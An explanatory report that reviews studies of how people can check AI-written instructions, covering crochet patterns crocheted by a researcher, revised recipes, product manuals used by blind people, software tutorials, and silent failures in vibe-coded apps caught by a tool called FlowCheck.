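The woman with the sun hat needs a crochet pattern if she wants to wear the hat as well as print it on an invitation. In November 2026 a researcher published the results of crocheting 40 AI-written patterns. They show how often such patterns fail and in what ways, but not how well users foresee the failures. The patterns do give some clues about which faults a user could catch before buying yarn.

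### From stitches to a shape

Crocheters make stitches by pulling yarn through loops with a hook. A pattern specifies the stitches, their order, and where to insert the hook. Crocheters work either in rows, turning the piece over after each one, or in rounds outwards from a central ring. Designers write patterns in abbreviations and repeats, and expect crocheters to know the conventions. For example, an American "single crochet" is a British "double crochet".

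A crochet pattern describes the finished shape only indirectly. According to Wardle (2026), in *Evaluating Physically Grounded Procedural Reasoning in VLMs through Real-World Execution*, it determines how the stitches connect, and the tension in the yarn then pulls them into a form. The same connections can produce different shapes, because the yarn, hook, tension and the crocheter's handling all affect a piece's form as well as its size. Mistakes can also take a lot of work to fix, since a crocheter who discovers in round 10 that round 3 was wrong has to undo everything in between.

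A flat circle is the simplest case. Suppose each stitch has height *H* and width *W*. A new round moves the edge outwards by *H*, so the circumference grows by 2π*H*, and filling that extra length takes

extra stitches per round = 2π*H* ÷ *W*.

If a single crochet stitch is about as tall as it is wide, this comes to 2π, or roughly six. A double crochet stitch (in American terms) is about twice as tall and needs about twelve. The table compares three single crochet patterns that start the same way.

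| | Add six every round | Double every round | Stop adding after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 6 stitches | 6 stitches | 6 stitches |
| Round 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Round 3 | 18 | 24 | 12 |
| Round 4 | 24 | 48 | 12 |
| Result | Flat disc | Ruffle | Cup |

For round 3 of the disc, the crocheter puts two stitches into one stitch and one into the next, and repeats. For round 3 of the ruffle, she puts two into every stitch. Both instructions are equally clear and both stitch totals are correct, but by round 4 the ruffle has 48 stitches along an edge with room for 24, so the fabric buckles. A reader who knows the rule of six can predict this from the page. A beginner has no reason to object, because neither pattern contradicts itself. Each of the three shapes is also right for some purpose. The woman needs something like the cup for the crown of her hat, though it would be a mistake if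 she were making a coaster.

Less regular shapes have no such simple rule. Wardle describes predicting an object from its pattern as a largely unsolved problem, even for specialised software.

### Forty patterns made by hand

Wardle's test, FoundationChain, uses photographs of ten small, flat crocheted pieces. They include a circle, a hexagon, a star, a quarter circle and a granny square, a design that most crocheters learn early. A typical piece has three or four rows or rounds, and the largest has 17. Wardle took the photographs specially for the test, so they could not have been in the models' training data, but many similar patterns probably were.

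Four vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, each wrote a pattern for every piece. The models were Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and Inkling. Each model first named the piece and described it in up to three sentences. It then planned how to make the piece by answering eleven questions, including ones about the overall shape and the number of rounds. Finally, it wrote the pattern using the photograph, description and plan.

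Wardle crocheted all 40 patterns, which took about 60 hours including the notes on errors. Wardle aimed to follow each pattern literally, without correcting it, and so used fixed rules for instructions that made no sense. When a round called for more stitches than the piece had room for, Wardle worked until the space ran out and went on to the next round. When a pattern gave two incompatible stopping points, Wardle stopped at whichever came first. Wardle started any repeat with no marked beginning from the beginning of the round, and skipped any instruction that referred to a place that did not exist. Wardle counted every use of a rule as an error.

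The scoring used eight types of error:

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | The piece has the wrong shape | A "flat circle" curls into a cup |
| Construction | The method is wrong | Rows for a piece that needs rounds |
| Stitches | The kinds of stitch are wrong | Tall stitches where the original has short ones |
| Size | The piece has too many or too few rows or rounds | Five rounds for a two-round hexagon |
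| Count | The instructions do not produce the stated total | A stated 6 groups of stitches, when the round makes 12 |
| State tracking | An instruction ignores what earlier steps produced | A round needs eight gaps, but the previous round made four |
| Hallucination | The pattern adds something the original lacks | A scalloped edge on a plain circle |
| Ambiguity | An instruction is vague or contradictory | "Repeat from" an asterisk that is missing |

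Each pattern received one point for each type of error it contained, however many times that type occurred. The patterns averaged 3.53 points. Only 4 of the 40 had no errors, and Gemini 3.7 Flash generated all 4. Gemini's ten patterns totaled 15 points, while the other models' totals ranged from 39 to 44.

The most common error was the wrong size, in 33 patterns, meaning that the number of rows or rounds differed from the original. Someone who wants a coaster may not care about an extra round. But 23 patterns produced the wrong shape, and 13 of the pieces did not lie flat, as nine curved into cups or domes and four ruffled. None of the four hexagon patterns produced a recognisable hexagon. Wardle also found the wrong stitches in 17 patterns and invented features in 13.

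### What a user could notice, and when

Wardle did not ask anyone to judge the patterns before crocheting them, so we can only infer from the errors what a beginner would notice.

A user who knows nothing about crochet could catch some of the faulty patterns by comparing the description with her photograph. In 17 of the 36 faulty patterns, the first error was already in the description. GPT-5.6 Terra named the hexagon "Six-Petal Floral Granny Square", and three of the models described the quarter circle as a square. This check is valuable because 12 of the faulty patterns gave clear, consistent instructions for a flat piece other than the one in the photograph.

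A correct description is a much weaker sign that the pattern will produce the right shape. In 14 of the 23 patterns that produced the wrong shape, the description and plan both gave the right one. Kimi K3 and Inkling both aimed for a flat circle, which Kimi K3 wrote should grow evenly each round. But neither pattern adds stitches after round 2, except in Inkling's scalloped edge.

Readers can find some further errors with simple arithmetic. Inkling's hexagon begins with a round of 12 stitches. In the next round, the crocheter works a group of three stitches into each of them, which makes 12 groups, but the pattern gives the total as 6. A beginner who knows what "each stitch" means can find this mistake before she starts. Wardle considers count, state-tracking and ambiguity errors the hardest to detect, because readers don't notice them in the text until someone makes the piece. That is plausible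 for a reader who skims, but a patient one could find at least some of them. She might still think she had misunderstood one of the many conventions in crochet patterns.

Other errors are much easier to find by crocheting the pattern. When a crocheter turns her work, she reaches the stitches of the last row in reverse order. Kimi K3 wrote one pattern that ignored this, so each row skipped stitches and came out shorter than the one before, although the stated stitch count stayed constant. To find this error by reading, someone would have to keep track of every stitch and gap. The printed totals don't help much, because models often ended a faulty row with a plausible total and wrote the next row as if that total were correct, so the totals can be consistent with each other even when they don't match the fabric.

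Gemini's hexagon had no such inconsistency. Its second round has two stitches on each side and a gap at each of the six corners, and all the totals are right. But the original has four stitches on each side, and two are too few. The error showed only when Wardle crocheted the pattern and the yarn pulled so tight that the corners disappeared and the piece became a circle.

Recognizing some faults requires knowledge of crochet, even when the piece is finished. A wrong stitch changes the texture, which a beginner may not notice or may blame on her yarn. An experienced crocheter can usually count the rows in a small piece, but a beginner may not see where one row ends and the next begins. Unlike Wardle, she may also distort the piece through uneven tension, so when her circle turns into a cup she may blame herself. She can tell from the finished object that something went wrong, but not necessarily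 that the pattern was at fault.

### Attempts to check patterns without making them

Software that could check a pattern would save users a lot of time and yarn. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CrochetBench* that crochet is unusually well suited to this because its instructions follow a formal grammar that a computer can check, whereas somebody has to cook a recipe to validate it. Their benchmark contains 6,085 patterns from a craft website, nearly all with photographs.

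In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a model writes a pattern from a photograph, and software measures how much of the wording matches the human original. In another, the model translates a human-written pattern into CrochetPARADE, a programming language for crochet. Software checks whether the program compiles, meaning that the computer accepts it as valid, then draws the object as a wireframe and compares the drawing with the photograph. Li and colleagues acknowledge that matching words cannot show whether a pattern works, and they offer the translation task as the remedy. Wardle tested all three measures and found serious problems with each.

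To test the wording scores, Wardle paired each human pattern with another picked at random, so a hat might be compared with a blanket. These mismatched pairs averaged 4.25 on BLEU, which measures shared short sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 100. Patterns for the wrong object would rank third among the benchmark's ten models on BLEU, second on a measure of shared letter sequences, and seventh on one of longer word order. The wording overlaps because all patterns use the same stock phrases. "Fasten off" appeared in both patterns in 77% of the pairs.

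Wardle then replaced every number in each pattern with a random one, an average of 137 changes per pattern. The scrambled versions still scored 64 on BLEU against their originals, far above any model's output. Because BLEU can stay this high with so many wrong numbers, it would hardly distinguish the flat circle from the ruffle.

The compilation test mostly measured how well a model knew CrochetPARADE, which few crocheters use. With the benchmark's own prompt, 7% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's programs compiled. This rose to 28% when Wardle added a short guide to the language, and to 64% with one chance to correct errors and some automatic repairs. Wardle also trained a small model on CrochetPARADE programs, which raised its rate from 1% to 73%, but when asked for an original pattern, it repeated a few stitches over and over. A valid program can also describe the wrong object. For example, doubling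 the stitches in every round ruffles the fabric, but the program is still valid because some crocheters want ruffles.

For the last measure, Wardle compared 134 of the drawings with photographs of 56 items. If the similarity score worked, each drawing would match the photograph of its own item best. On average, the right photograph ranked 26th out of 56, compared with 28.5 for random ordering. Even a correct program can score badly. Wardle translated the hexagon pattern by hand, and the resulting drawing scored 0.184 against a photograph of the real piece, where CrochetBench treats 0.6 as a good match.

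These results discredit the scores, but computer checks may still be useful. A compiler can find undefined stitches and unbalanced brackets in thousands of patterns with little effort. A person might also see from a wireframe that a disc will ruffle, even if the similarity score doesn't reflect it. Wardle's tests don't cover this use, which would depend on an accurate translation of the pattern.

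### How far the results reach

FoundationChain measures models, not users, and only one person, Wardle, did the crocheting. Wardle knew the correct patterns and which model had written each attempt. Wardle argues that any lapse in following a pattern literally would more likely have repaired it than damaged it, so the error rates are, if anything, too low. But because the rules required literal reading, the error rates may be too high for a practised user who wants a coaster and will guess where a missing asterisk belongs or add a few stitches when the edge begins to curl. Such a user could get a usable piece from some of the failed patterns, although Wardle judged most of the failures too severe for a generous reading to fix.

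Wardle also restricted the models' extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. It was off for three models and on the lowest setting for Gemini, which doesn't allow it to be turned off. This difference may have contributed to Gemini's lead. In a separate test, where the models only had to count the rows or rounds in each photograph, more reasoning did not make them more accurate. But that task depends largely on seeing the rows, and reasoning before writing a pattern might still help a model detect that 12 stitches cannot produce 6 groups. Each model made one attempt at each piece, in late August and early September 2026, and newer models may do better.

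The task also gives the model a photograph, which it could misread, whereas the woman would probably type her request for a hat. But a hat is harder than a flat piece with four rounds, because it has to curve in the right places and fit a head.

### Faulty patterns on sale

Buyers have run into such failures outside the laboratory. *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy’s handmade promise* (Sataua, 2026) recounts complaints from 2024 about patterns on Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts. The finished toys looked nothing like the pictures in the listings, which the buyers suspected were AI-generated. *Don’t Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online* (Bellingcat, 2025) describes a seller who listed crocheted cows and confirmed to unhappy customers that the images came from AI.

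Experience helps some people catch a bad pattern before they make it. The crochet designer Toni Lipsey, in *Fake Crochet Patterns Are Fooling Makers. Here’s How to Spot Them*, describes buying a fake version of her own bag pattern. The materials and measurements sounded right at first, but none of them made sense when she read them as a crocheter. One of her readers bought a pattern for a wall hanging and saw after downloading it that neither set of written instructions matched the chart. Another expected a top with ribbed edges, but the pattern had no edging, though it isn't clear that AI wrote that one. The seller offered to help the buyer "understand the pattern", which implied that the buyer had misread it. People who accept that explanation, or who never notice a fault, are unlikely to write about it, so such accounts can't show how often buyers are fooled.

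On 22 October 2026 Etsy banned AI-generated patterns, recipes and other instructions because buyers may discover errors only after putting in time and materials (Morton, 2026, *Etsy Bans AI-Generated Patterns, Tightens Listing Photo Rules*). Etsy still allows AI-generated art if sellers disclose it. The policy roughly separates outputs that buyers can inspect directly from instructions that they have to follow. Sellers of patterns must also show a real result made from the instructions (Rijo, 2026, *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing*).

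Such a photograph is useful evidence only if it shows an object made from the pattern. Sataua describes a Reddit user who bought plans for a picnic table and received instructions for a different one. The listing used a furniture company's photograph without permission. It is unclear whether AI was involved, but a crochet seller could misuse a photograph in the same way. Someone who asks a chatbot for a pattern doesn't get even this much evidence, because no one has made the object yet.

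There seems to be no published experiment in which crafters judged patterns before making them. Wardle plans to release the 40 patterns with photographs of the results, which would make such an experiment fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask beginners and experienced crocheters to predict whether each piece will match its target, then compare their predictions with the photographs. They would need to add more patterns that work, so participants couldn't score well by rejecting everything.

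## Recipes and household instructions

Wardle crocheted AI-written patterns without first asking anyone to judge them. An early study of AI-revised recipes collected readers' judgments but did not report that anyone cooked the dishes.

### Recipes judged on the page

In *Large Language Models as Sous Chefs*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite online recipes to make them easier to follow. The model received the ingredients and original steps, and could split, merge, clarify or delete steps. Twelve crowd workers then judged eight of the revisions, and each revision received three verdicts. Workers saw one version in full and the other version one step at a time. For each of these steps, they marked whether the full version contained it and, if not, whether it was valid for the dish. They then chose the better version.

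Workers preferred the AI's revision in 15 of the 24 verdicts (62.5%) and the original in 8 (33.3%). But the way the versions appeared on the screen seems to have mattered at least as much. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Preferred the revision | Preferred the original | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision shown in full | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Original shown in full | 5 | 7 | 0 |

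Workers chose the version they had seen in full 17 times and the other version 6 times, a wider gap than the one between the AI's version and the original. Each row covers four different recipes, so some of the difference could come from the recipes. Even so, the headline figure is weak evidence that readers preferred the AI's version.

It is even weaker evidence about the food. Workers rated their familiarity with the dish at 2.58 out of 5 on average. They could tell that a recipe was clearly laid out, but many had little basis for predicting how the dish would turn out.

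A revised recipe for small apple pies is easier to follow than the original because it names the ingredients to combine, instead of calling them the "first 5 ingredients", and splits one long step into four. But it omits the instruction to cut a vent in each lid, which lets steam escape. A reader can spot the omission by comparing the two versions closely, but someone who has only the revision may not find out until the filling leaks in the oven.

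In earlier trials, Hwang and colleagues had asked for recipes by giving only the name of the dish. The recipe for "paleo paella" used cauliflower florets, but to replace the rice, the cauliflower should have been chopped into rice-sized pieces. Hwang and colleagues point out that home cooks may lack the knowledge to catch such errors and so end up with a dish they didn't want. Current models are far better than GPT-3.5, so its error rate is only of historical interest, but cooks still have difficulty judging an unfamiliar dish from its recipe.

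### Assembling and setting products by touch

Blind people often photograph a printed manual and ask an AI app to turn it into instructions they can follow. Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Instructions*, first interviewed 15 blind people about household products they had recently assembled, learned to use or repaired. The interviewees estimated that they succeeded without human help only about 10% of the time, even after combining manuals, AI tools and videos.

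The researchers then watched seven other blind people work with four products. Participants used the AI tools they normally relied on, mostly Be My AI, an app for blind users that ran on GPT-4 during the study in mid-2025. The time limits were roughly four times what sighted people had needed with the original manuals.

| Task | Time limit | Average share of steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble part of a desk organizer | 32 minutes | 11% |
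| Assemble a ring light | 12 minutes | 48% |
| Set a lamp timer, then repair a fault | 24 minutes | 11% for setting, 0% for repair |
| Set an alarm clock, then repair a fault | 16 minutes | 0% for both |

A step counted as correct only if the participant completed it without human help, and after one error all later steps counted as wrong. Someone who attached the ring light's phone holder correctly, got the next step wrong and then did the last one perfectly would score one out of three. The percentages therefore measure how far people got before their first error, not what share of the AI's instructions was wrong.

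Padma Reddy and colleagues write in their introduction that no participant completed a task independently, but their results include one success in 28 attempts, by a former carpenter who assembled the ring light in 10 minutes. He also completed three of the four steps on the desk organizer, where everyone else scored zero. Two participants who rated themselves as experts with AI tools did worse on both. The carpenter knew how parts usually fit together, which helped him fill gaps in the instructions. He too scored zero on the timer and the alarm clock, where carpentry didn't help.

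### From a wrong answer to a dead end

The desk organizer has two wooden side panels, which the manual labels A, and several rectangular pieces of metal mesh, which it labels B, C and D. The mesh pieces feel much alike. In the first step, the user slides the D pieces into grooves in the side panels and screws B and C between them.

Be My AI had described part B to one participant, a 68-year-old beginner with AI tools, as "a rectangular panel", which fitted several of the pieces in front of her. She sent a photograph, said she could feel a wooden panel and many meshes with little circles and rods, and asked which to use. Be My AI replied that B was the single wooden panel and that she should set the meshes aside for later steps. But B, C and D are all meshes, so following this answer would leave a user with two side panels and nothing to join them. She completed none of the four steps unaided.

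The reply was polite and detailed, and it included a reason, that B was the only wooden panel of its kind in the diagram. A sighted user could have compared the diagram with the parts and seen that this was false. She could not check it independently, and asking again would have been unreliable, since the same app described part B to another participant as a screw.

When participants asked for help, an experimenter described how the parts felt, such as by explaining that Part B was the mesh with round bumps along its longer side. The experimenter also explained how to confirm each step, such as by feeling that a groove held only one mesh and that the mesh did not slope. Participants then needed nearly 80% fewer clarifications than they had with the AI tools. This suggests that poor instructions were a bigger obstacle than the physical work. However, the experimenter could see the product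 and tell participants whether a step was right, so better wording was only part of the help.

### Separating AI errors from other causes

Padma Reddy and colleagues classified 64% of the AI's answers as hallucinations, meaning confident statements that were false or did not belong to the current step. Participants usually noticed when an answer was about the wrong step and recovered by asking again. Invented parts and false descriptions caused more trouble because people kept searching for things that did not exist.

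Other answers were accurate, but blind participants couldn't use them. Even when participants asked for cues they could feel, about 80% of the responses relied on colours, printed labels or figures. A blind user can't follow an instruction to press "the red button", for example. Participants spent 20–30% of their time on the tasks asking again for answers they could use.

Some of the trouble came from the manuals. When a screen reader (software that reads on-screen text aloud) read the timer's PDF, the English and Spanish text came out mixed together. Pop-up advertisements on the ring light's web page made several participants skip steps or do them out of order. Layout and format problems, including photographs that had to be retaken, took up about 10–15% of the time. The manuals for the timer and the alarm clock had no troubleshooting advice, which partly explains the zeros for repairs.

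The study had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether people did better or worse with the tools than with the manual alone. It does show that the tools, at least in their mid-2025 versions, were not enough.

It also shows that whether someone can check an output directly depends on the person as well as the purpose. The timer's dial has printed markings and a flat arrow labelled "TIME NOW". A sighted person can see at once whether the arrow points to the right hour, but a blind person can't feel the markings and may discover a mistake only when the lamp fails to come on.

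### What it costs to check, and whom to blame

Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed 14 blind people about getting help with computer problems. Several of the same researchers conducted the study of manuals, and 14 of its 15 interviewees match these 14 people in age and history of sight loss. The two groups are therefore probably mostly the same people, so the two sets of interviews are not independent evidence.

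The interviewees said that checking was slow. One said she has to carry out the suggested step, wait for the screen reader to announce the result, and sometimes undo the step to be sure. A sighted person can often see that the button mentioned in a false instruction is missing, but a blind person has to go through the whole menu to find out. Some steps are also too risky to try. Another interviewee refused to follow advice to reset a program because this could erase the accessibility settings he depends on.

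Comparing several AI tools is safer but takes a lot of work. Only two of the 15 people in the manual study deliberately photographed the same page with more than one app and waited for the answers to agree before acting. Even then, two apps can misread the same diagram in the same way.

When a step fails, the user still has to work out why. One man interviewed by Kodandaram and colleagues repeated an AI-suggested fix two or three times, thinking he had missed something, before concluding that it was wrong. In the manual study, a woman who searched the surface of a device for a button that did not exist said, "You start doubting yourself instead of the instructions."

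This self-doubt is reasonable, because a bad instruction and a clumsy attempt at a good one can produce the same result. Suppose that a share *w* of instructions is wrong and that wrong ones never work. If the user bungles a correct instruction with probability *s* on each try, then after *n* failed attempts

chance that the instruction is wrong = *w* ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *s*ⁿ).

The table gives the result when one instruction in ten is wrong.

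| Failed attempts | User who bungles 10% of tries | User who bungles 50% of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 18% |
| 2 | 92% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 47% |

A practised user can blame the instruction with some confidence after two failures. Even after three failures, a user who often makes mistakes, or can't tell whether she is making them, should suspect herself slightly more than the instruction. In practice, someone who has misunderstood an instruction will probably misunderstand it the same way next time, so repeated failures are weaker evidence against the instruction than the formula implies.

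The interviewees wanted each instruction to contain a single action and to say what they should feel or hear afterwards, such as one click, and what to do if it doesn't happen. A user who feels the click knows she has carried out the step as described, so if the product still doesn't work, she has better grounds for blaming the instructions. Without such cues, an error can stay hidden for several steps. One man assembling a utility cart thought a part had fitted, noticed later that something felt off, and had to start over after a sighted volunteer told him by video call that it was wrong.

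### Generated pictures of the user's own workspace

Wu, Li and colleagues had much better results with sighted people in *Generative Tutorial* (September 2026). They gave 24 participants a headset that displayed guidance beside their real workspace. For each step, AI models generated a picture of the intended result and a short video of the action, both showing the participant's own table and tools. Each participant made a strawberry matcha latte and red-bean mochi (filled rice cakes), set a dinner table and arranged a bouquet, using the generated guidance for two tasks and stills and clips from YouTube tutorials for the other two.

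Two raters who did not know which guidance a participant had used scored every step against a checklist. Scores averaged 92.8 out of 100 with generated guidance and 86.6 with the YouTube material. Participants also found the generated pictures easier to relate to what was in front of them, but did not finish the tasks any faster.

This does not contradict the study of blind users, because the AI's role here was much smaller. Wu and colleagues wrote the steps themselves, and participants could read or hear the same text in both conditions, so the AI could introduce errors only in the illustrations. Wu and colleagues had tested image and video generators beforehand and found at least one fault in 67 of 86 pictures and 82 of 90 videos. They therefore favoured low-risk, reversible actions whose results people could check by eye.

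Even so, some participants had trouble deciding whether a mistake was theirs or in the guidance. Participants reported something that seemed wrong or mismatched in 26 of 48 trials with generated guidance and in 21 of 48 with YouTube material, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant easily ignored a cup that gained a second handle. Another went back over earlier steps when a rubber band unexpectedly appeared in a video about flowers. A third became nervous whenever the table did not match the picture, and relaxed after deciding that the generator had caused the mismatch.

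The generated pictures also made people quicker to decide that a step was finished. They confirmed completion an average of 1.5 seconds after their last movement, compared with 2.5 seconds with YouTube material. Table setting had one of the clearest reductions in this interval, yet only 6 of 12 participants put the dessert spoon in the right place with generated guidance, compared with 10 of 12 with YouTube material. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to treat speed or confidence as a sign of accurate judgement.

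### Computer tutorials judged by an expert reader

Another favourable result comes from *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that operate desktop software. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote some of the tutorials for the agents after searching the web and seeing a screenshot of the task. For 20 tasks, one of the researchers read the AI's tutorial and one that people had found online, and judged whether each would work if followed exactly.

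The researcher rated 18 of the AI's tutorials correct and 2 partly correct, and preferred the AI's version in 17 of the 20 pairs. The researcher rated 15 of the online tutorials correct and 4 partly correct, with no verdict reported for the other. The AI's tutorials named the files and buttons on the screen, while the online ones described a feature in general terms.

Someone experienced with the operating system had already tested each online tutorial by following it, and had completed the task every time. The reader still found required steps missing from four of them. One, on changing the colour of slide numbers, left out the step of opening the view where that setting can be changed. The tester had probably done this step without noticing that the instructions omitted it.

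Someone who only reads a set of instructions can also miss faults that would show up as soon as they followed it. Outside the sample of 20, Gemini wrote a tutorial for travelling to Neptune in Celestia, an astronomy program. It told the user to select Neptune in a list and then press G, double-click, or right-click and choose a command, and it treated the three options as equivalent. When Nguyen and colleagues tried them, only the right-click worked. Pressing G made the list jump to Gonggong, a dwarf planet whose name starts with that letter, and double-clicking opened a list of Neptune's moons. The G key would have worked if the user had first clicked on the picture of space, but the tutorial left out that step. A sighted person would see that the view still showed Earth and could try another option within seconds.

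Nguyen and colleagues also had AI agents carry out 110 tasks with each kind of tutorial. In one setup, the agents completed 75.0% of the tasks with the AI's tutorials, 74.5% with the online ones and 69.6% with none. This supports the reader's view that the AI's tutorials were about as useful as the online ones, but it doesn't show how well a lay user could use them.

Several things could explain why these tutorials did so much better than the instructions for blind users. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a much newer model than GPT-4, and it had a clean screenshot of common software instead of a hand-held photograph of a folded leaflet. The tutorials could also refer to menu items by the names shown on the screen, whereas the piece of mesh called "B" had no label on it. The two scores also measure different things. "18 of 20" counts tutorials that should work if followed perfectly, while the blind participants'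 scores count steps completed before the first error. Even with flawless instructions, a person who carries out each step correctly 90% of the time would finish a six-step task without error only 53% of the time, and would complete an average of 70% of the steps before the first error.

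## Apps built by people who do not read code

A person following a computer tutorial can often see on the screen whether a step has worked. Someone who asks an AI system for a whole app can rely less on the screen, because an app also does a lot out of sight, such as saving entries, calculating with them and controlling who can see them.

People without programming skills can now build apps by *vibe coding*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in early 2025 for programming while forgetting that the code exists. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) defines it as producing software by describing goals in ordinary language and prompting repeatedly, with minimal review of the code. On platforms such as Lovable, users type a request into a chat window, try the app in a preview beside it, and type the changes they want. Lovable reported more than eight million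 users and over 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026).

Users who do not read code can test an app by trying it, just as they can test a crochet pattern by following it, though trying an app takes seconds and uses no materials. But each trial covers only the buttons they press and the data they enter, and it doesn't show how the app stores and handles data.

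### A discount that exists only as a message

Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, give the example of a shopping app whose owner asks an AI system to add promotional codes. The AI adds a box for the code and an "Apply" button. Suppose a customer has $50 of goods in her basket and enters SAVE20, a valid code for 20% off. When she clicks the button, the app takes these steps:

1. It reads the code and finds that it is valid.
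2. It fetches the saved total, $50.
3. It multiplies this by 0.8 and gets $40.
4. It displays "Discount applied!"
5. It stops, without displaying or saving the $40.

The customer's total is still $50. An owner who clicks the button, sees the message and moves on will miss this silent behavioural failure.

To expose the fault, she has to note the total before clicking, work out what it should become, and compare that with the result. Here, a glance at the total after the click is enough for the comparison. She should also reload the page and check the total again, because a similar fault could display $40 without saving it, and the total would go back to $50 after the reload.

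Clicking "Apply" twice is another useful test. The obvious repair is to display the new total and save it, but each click would then take 20% off the already discounted total. The customer would pay $32 after two clicks and $25.60 after three.

The owner can do all this without reading code, but she has to know what should happen and think of ways it could go wrong. If the app looks professional, she may be less likely to check. *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016) cites an experiment in which developers were more confident that a large, nicely formatted spreadsheet was correct than a small, badly formatted one.

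### Failures that appear as an app changes

Vir and colleagues studied what kinds of silent failure occur by having three coding systems (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable) each build four apps: a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. For each app, the system followed four scripted stages in which it generated a first version, added a feature, restructured the app and modified a feature. The researchers wrote down beforehand what each app should do and checked the results by hand.

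They found 23 distinct failures and sorted them into five categories. The last column of the table lists a possible way for a user to expose each example failure.

| Category | Example | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The display doesn't match the data or action | Clicking a small picture opens a different one | Compare the two pictures |
| A later change drops an earlier rule | A task can jump from "not started" to "finished", which the user had forbidden | Try the forbidden move again after each change |
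| The app offers something it can't do | Dropping a card on the archive area has no effect | Try everything the screen offers |
| A later change breaks a working feature | Task cards no longer show their status | Look at old features again after each change |
| The app saves data wrongly or not at all | After a reload, the list of favourites contains different pictures | Reload the page and compare |

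In 11 of the 23 failures, the link between a user's action and a visible effect was missing or wrong, as with the promotional code. Every app and every system had at least one failure. But Vir and colleagues examined only 12 builds and chose the requests themselves, so the count is weak evidence of how often a typical app fails.

Dropped rules and broken features are especially easy to miss because the user may already have tested them successfully. Suppose an app gains one feature in each of ten rounds. Testing each feature once, when it is new, takes 10 tests. Retesting everything after every change takes

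1 + 2 + … + 10 = (10 × 11) ÷ 2 = 55 tests.

Many users will probably skip most of the extra 45.

Some users also accept faults knowingly. In *Vibe coding* (2025), a user who had expected a complete diagram was satisfied with "80% of the way". Accepting a result like that isn't an error of judgement if it is good enough for the user's own goal, even though an outside tester would list the faults.

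### Checking an expectation against the code

FlowCheck, the tool that Vir and colleagues built, lets a user state what the app should do by pointing at it. It lays a template over the running app, roughly "when I do this, these things update", and the user fills it in by clicking on parts of the screen. For the promotional code, she would select the "Apply" button and then the total. FlowCheck turns this into a formal statement:

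P(total updates | user clicks "Apply") = 1.

The notation comes from probability, but the current version allows only two values, 1 for "always" and 0 for "never". To check the statement, FlowCheck uses CodeQL to convert the code into a searchable database, then looks for any route through the code that starts with the click and ends without updating the total. In the faulty shop, no route updates the total, so the check fails. The user can also require that the total depend on the code entered, or that a change remain after a reload.

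FlowCheck examines the app without running it, so it can check routes that the user never thought to try. In a test app modelled on Airbnb, one fault was that the cost updated only for bookings of up to four guests. An owner who tried a booking for two would see the right price, but FlowCheck would find the fault in the route for five.

Vir and colleagues had an AI agent plant 30 faults in four test apps, and FlowCheck caught all of them with no false alarms. They also asked Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro to find the bugs in the faulty code, using three prompts of increasing detail. Claude did best, finding 26 of the 30 with the most detailed prompt, but most results were far lower. In some cases a model found the fault but explained it away. One noticed that a quantity limit applied to only one product but, without knowing what the owner intended, concluded that its absence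 elsewhere was probably intentional.

This comparison favours FlowCheck because the researchers created the faults by breaking expectations they had already written in FlowCheck's language. FlowCheck therefore had exact instructions about what to look for, while the models had at most a list of features and a general checklist. Of the 23 failures that the researchers did not plant, FlowCheck could fully check only 11. It checks where a value comes from but not the arithmetic, so a discount of 2% instead of 20% could pass. It also cannot fully check apps that use frameworks such as React, which build the page while the app is running. Deng and colleagues found that React is one of the main technologies in vibe-coded apps.

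Vir and colleagues did not test FlowCheck with non-programmers, and describe a study with vibe coders as future work. They set the expectations for the evaluation themselves, whereas a lay user would have to come up with her own. An owner who thinks of requiring the total to change would probably also think of looking at it. Precise statements are also harder to write than they seem. Taken literally, the formula above would fail a shop that correctly leaves the total unchanged when a customer enters an invalid code, so the owner would have to add a condition. But once she has a correct statement, FlowCheck could recheck it after each change, saving her much of the retesting.

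Research on spreadsheets offers some evidence that untrained people can benefit from such help. *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) describes a method in which users enter test values and mark each result as correct or incorrect. Users of this method found more faults, even without training in testing. Like FlowCheck, the method relies on the user's knowledge of what should happen, unlike the plain-language explanations of code that Virk and Liu (2025) showed to business users in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*.

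### What builders say about checking

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, 54 in each of three groups. Non-developers had no formal programming training or professional experience, novices had done some coursework or small projects, and professionals had written or reviewed code for work or research. The table shows median answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the statements paraphrased.

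| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated code looks right but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| When there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

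Only the last two rows show statistically significant differences. The groups held similar views of code quality and were equally likely to run the code to see if it worked. Non-developers differed in what they did when something went wrong.

Respondents also reported how often they check AI-generated code before using it. About 45% of professionals said they always do, and about 45% of novices chose "often". The only respondents who said they never check were non-developers.

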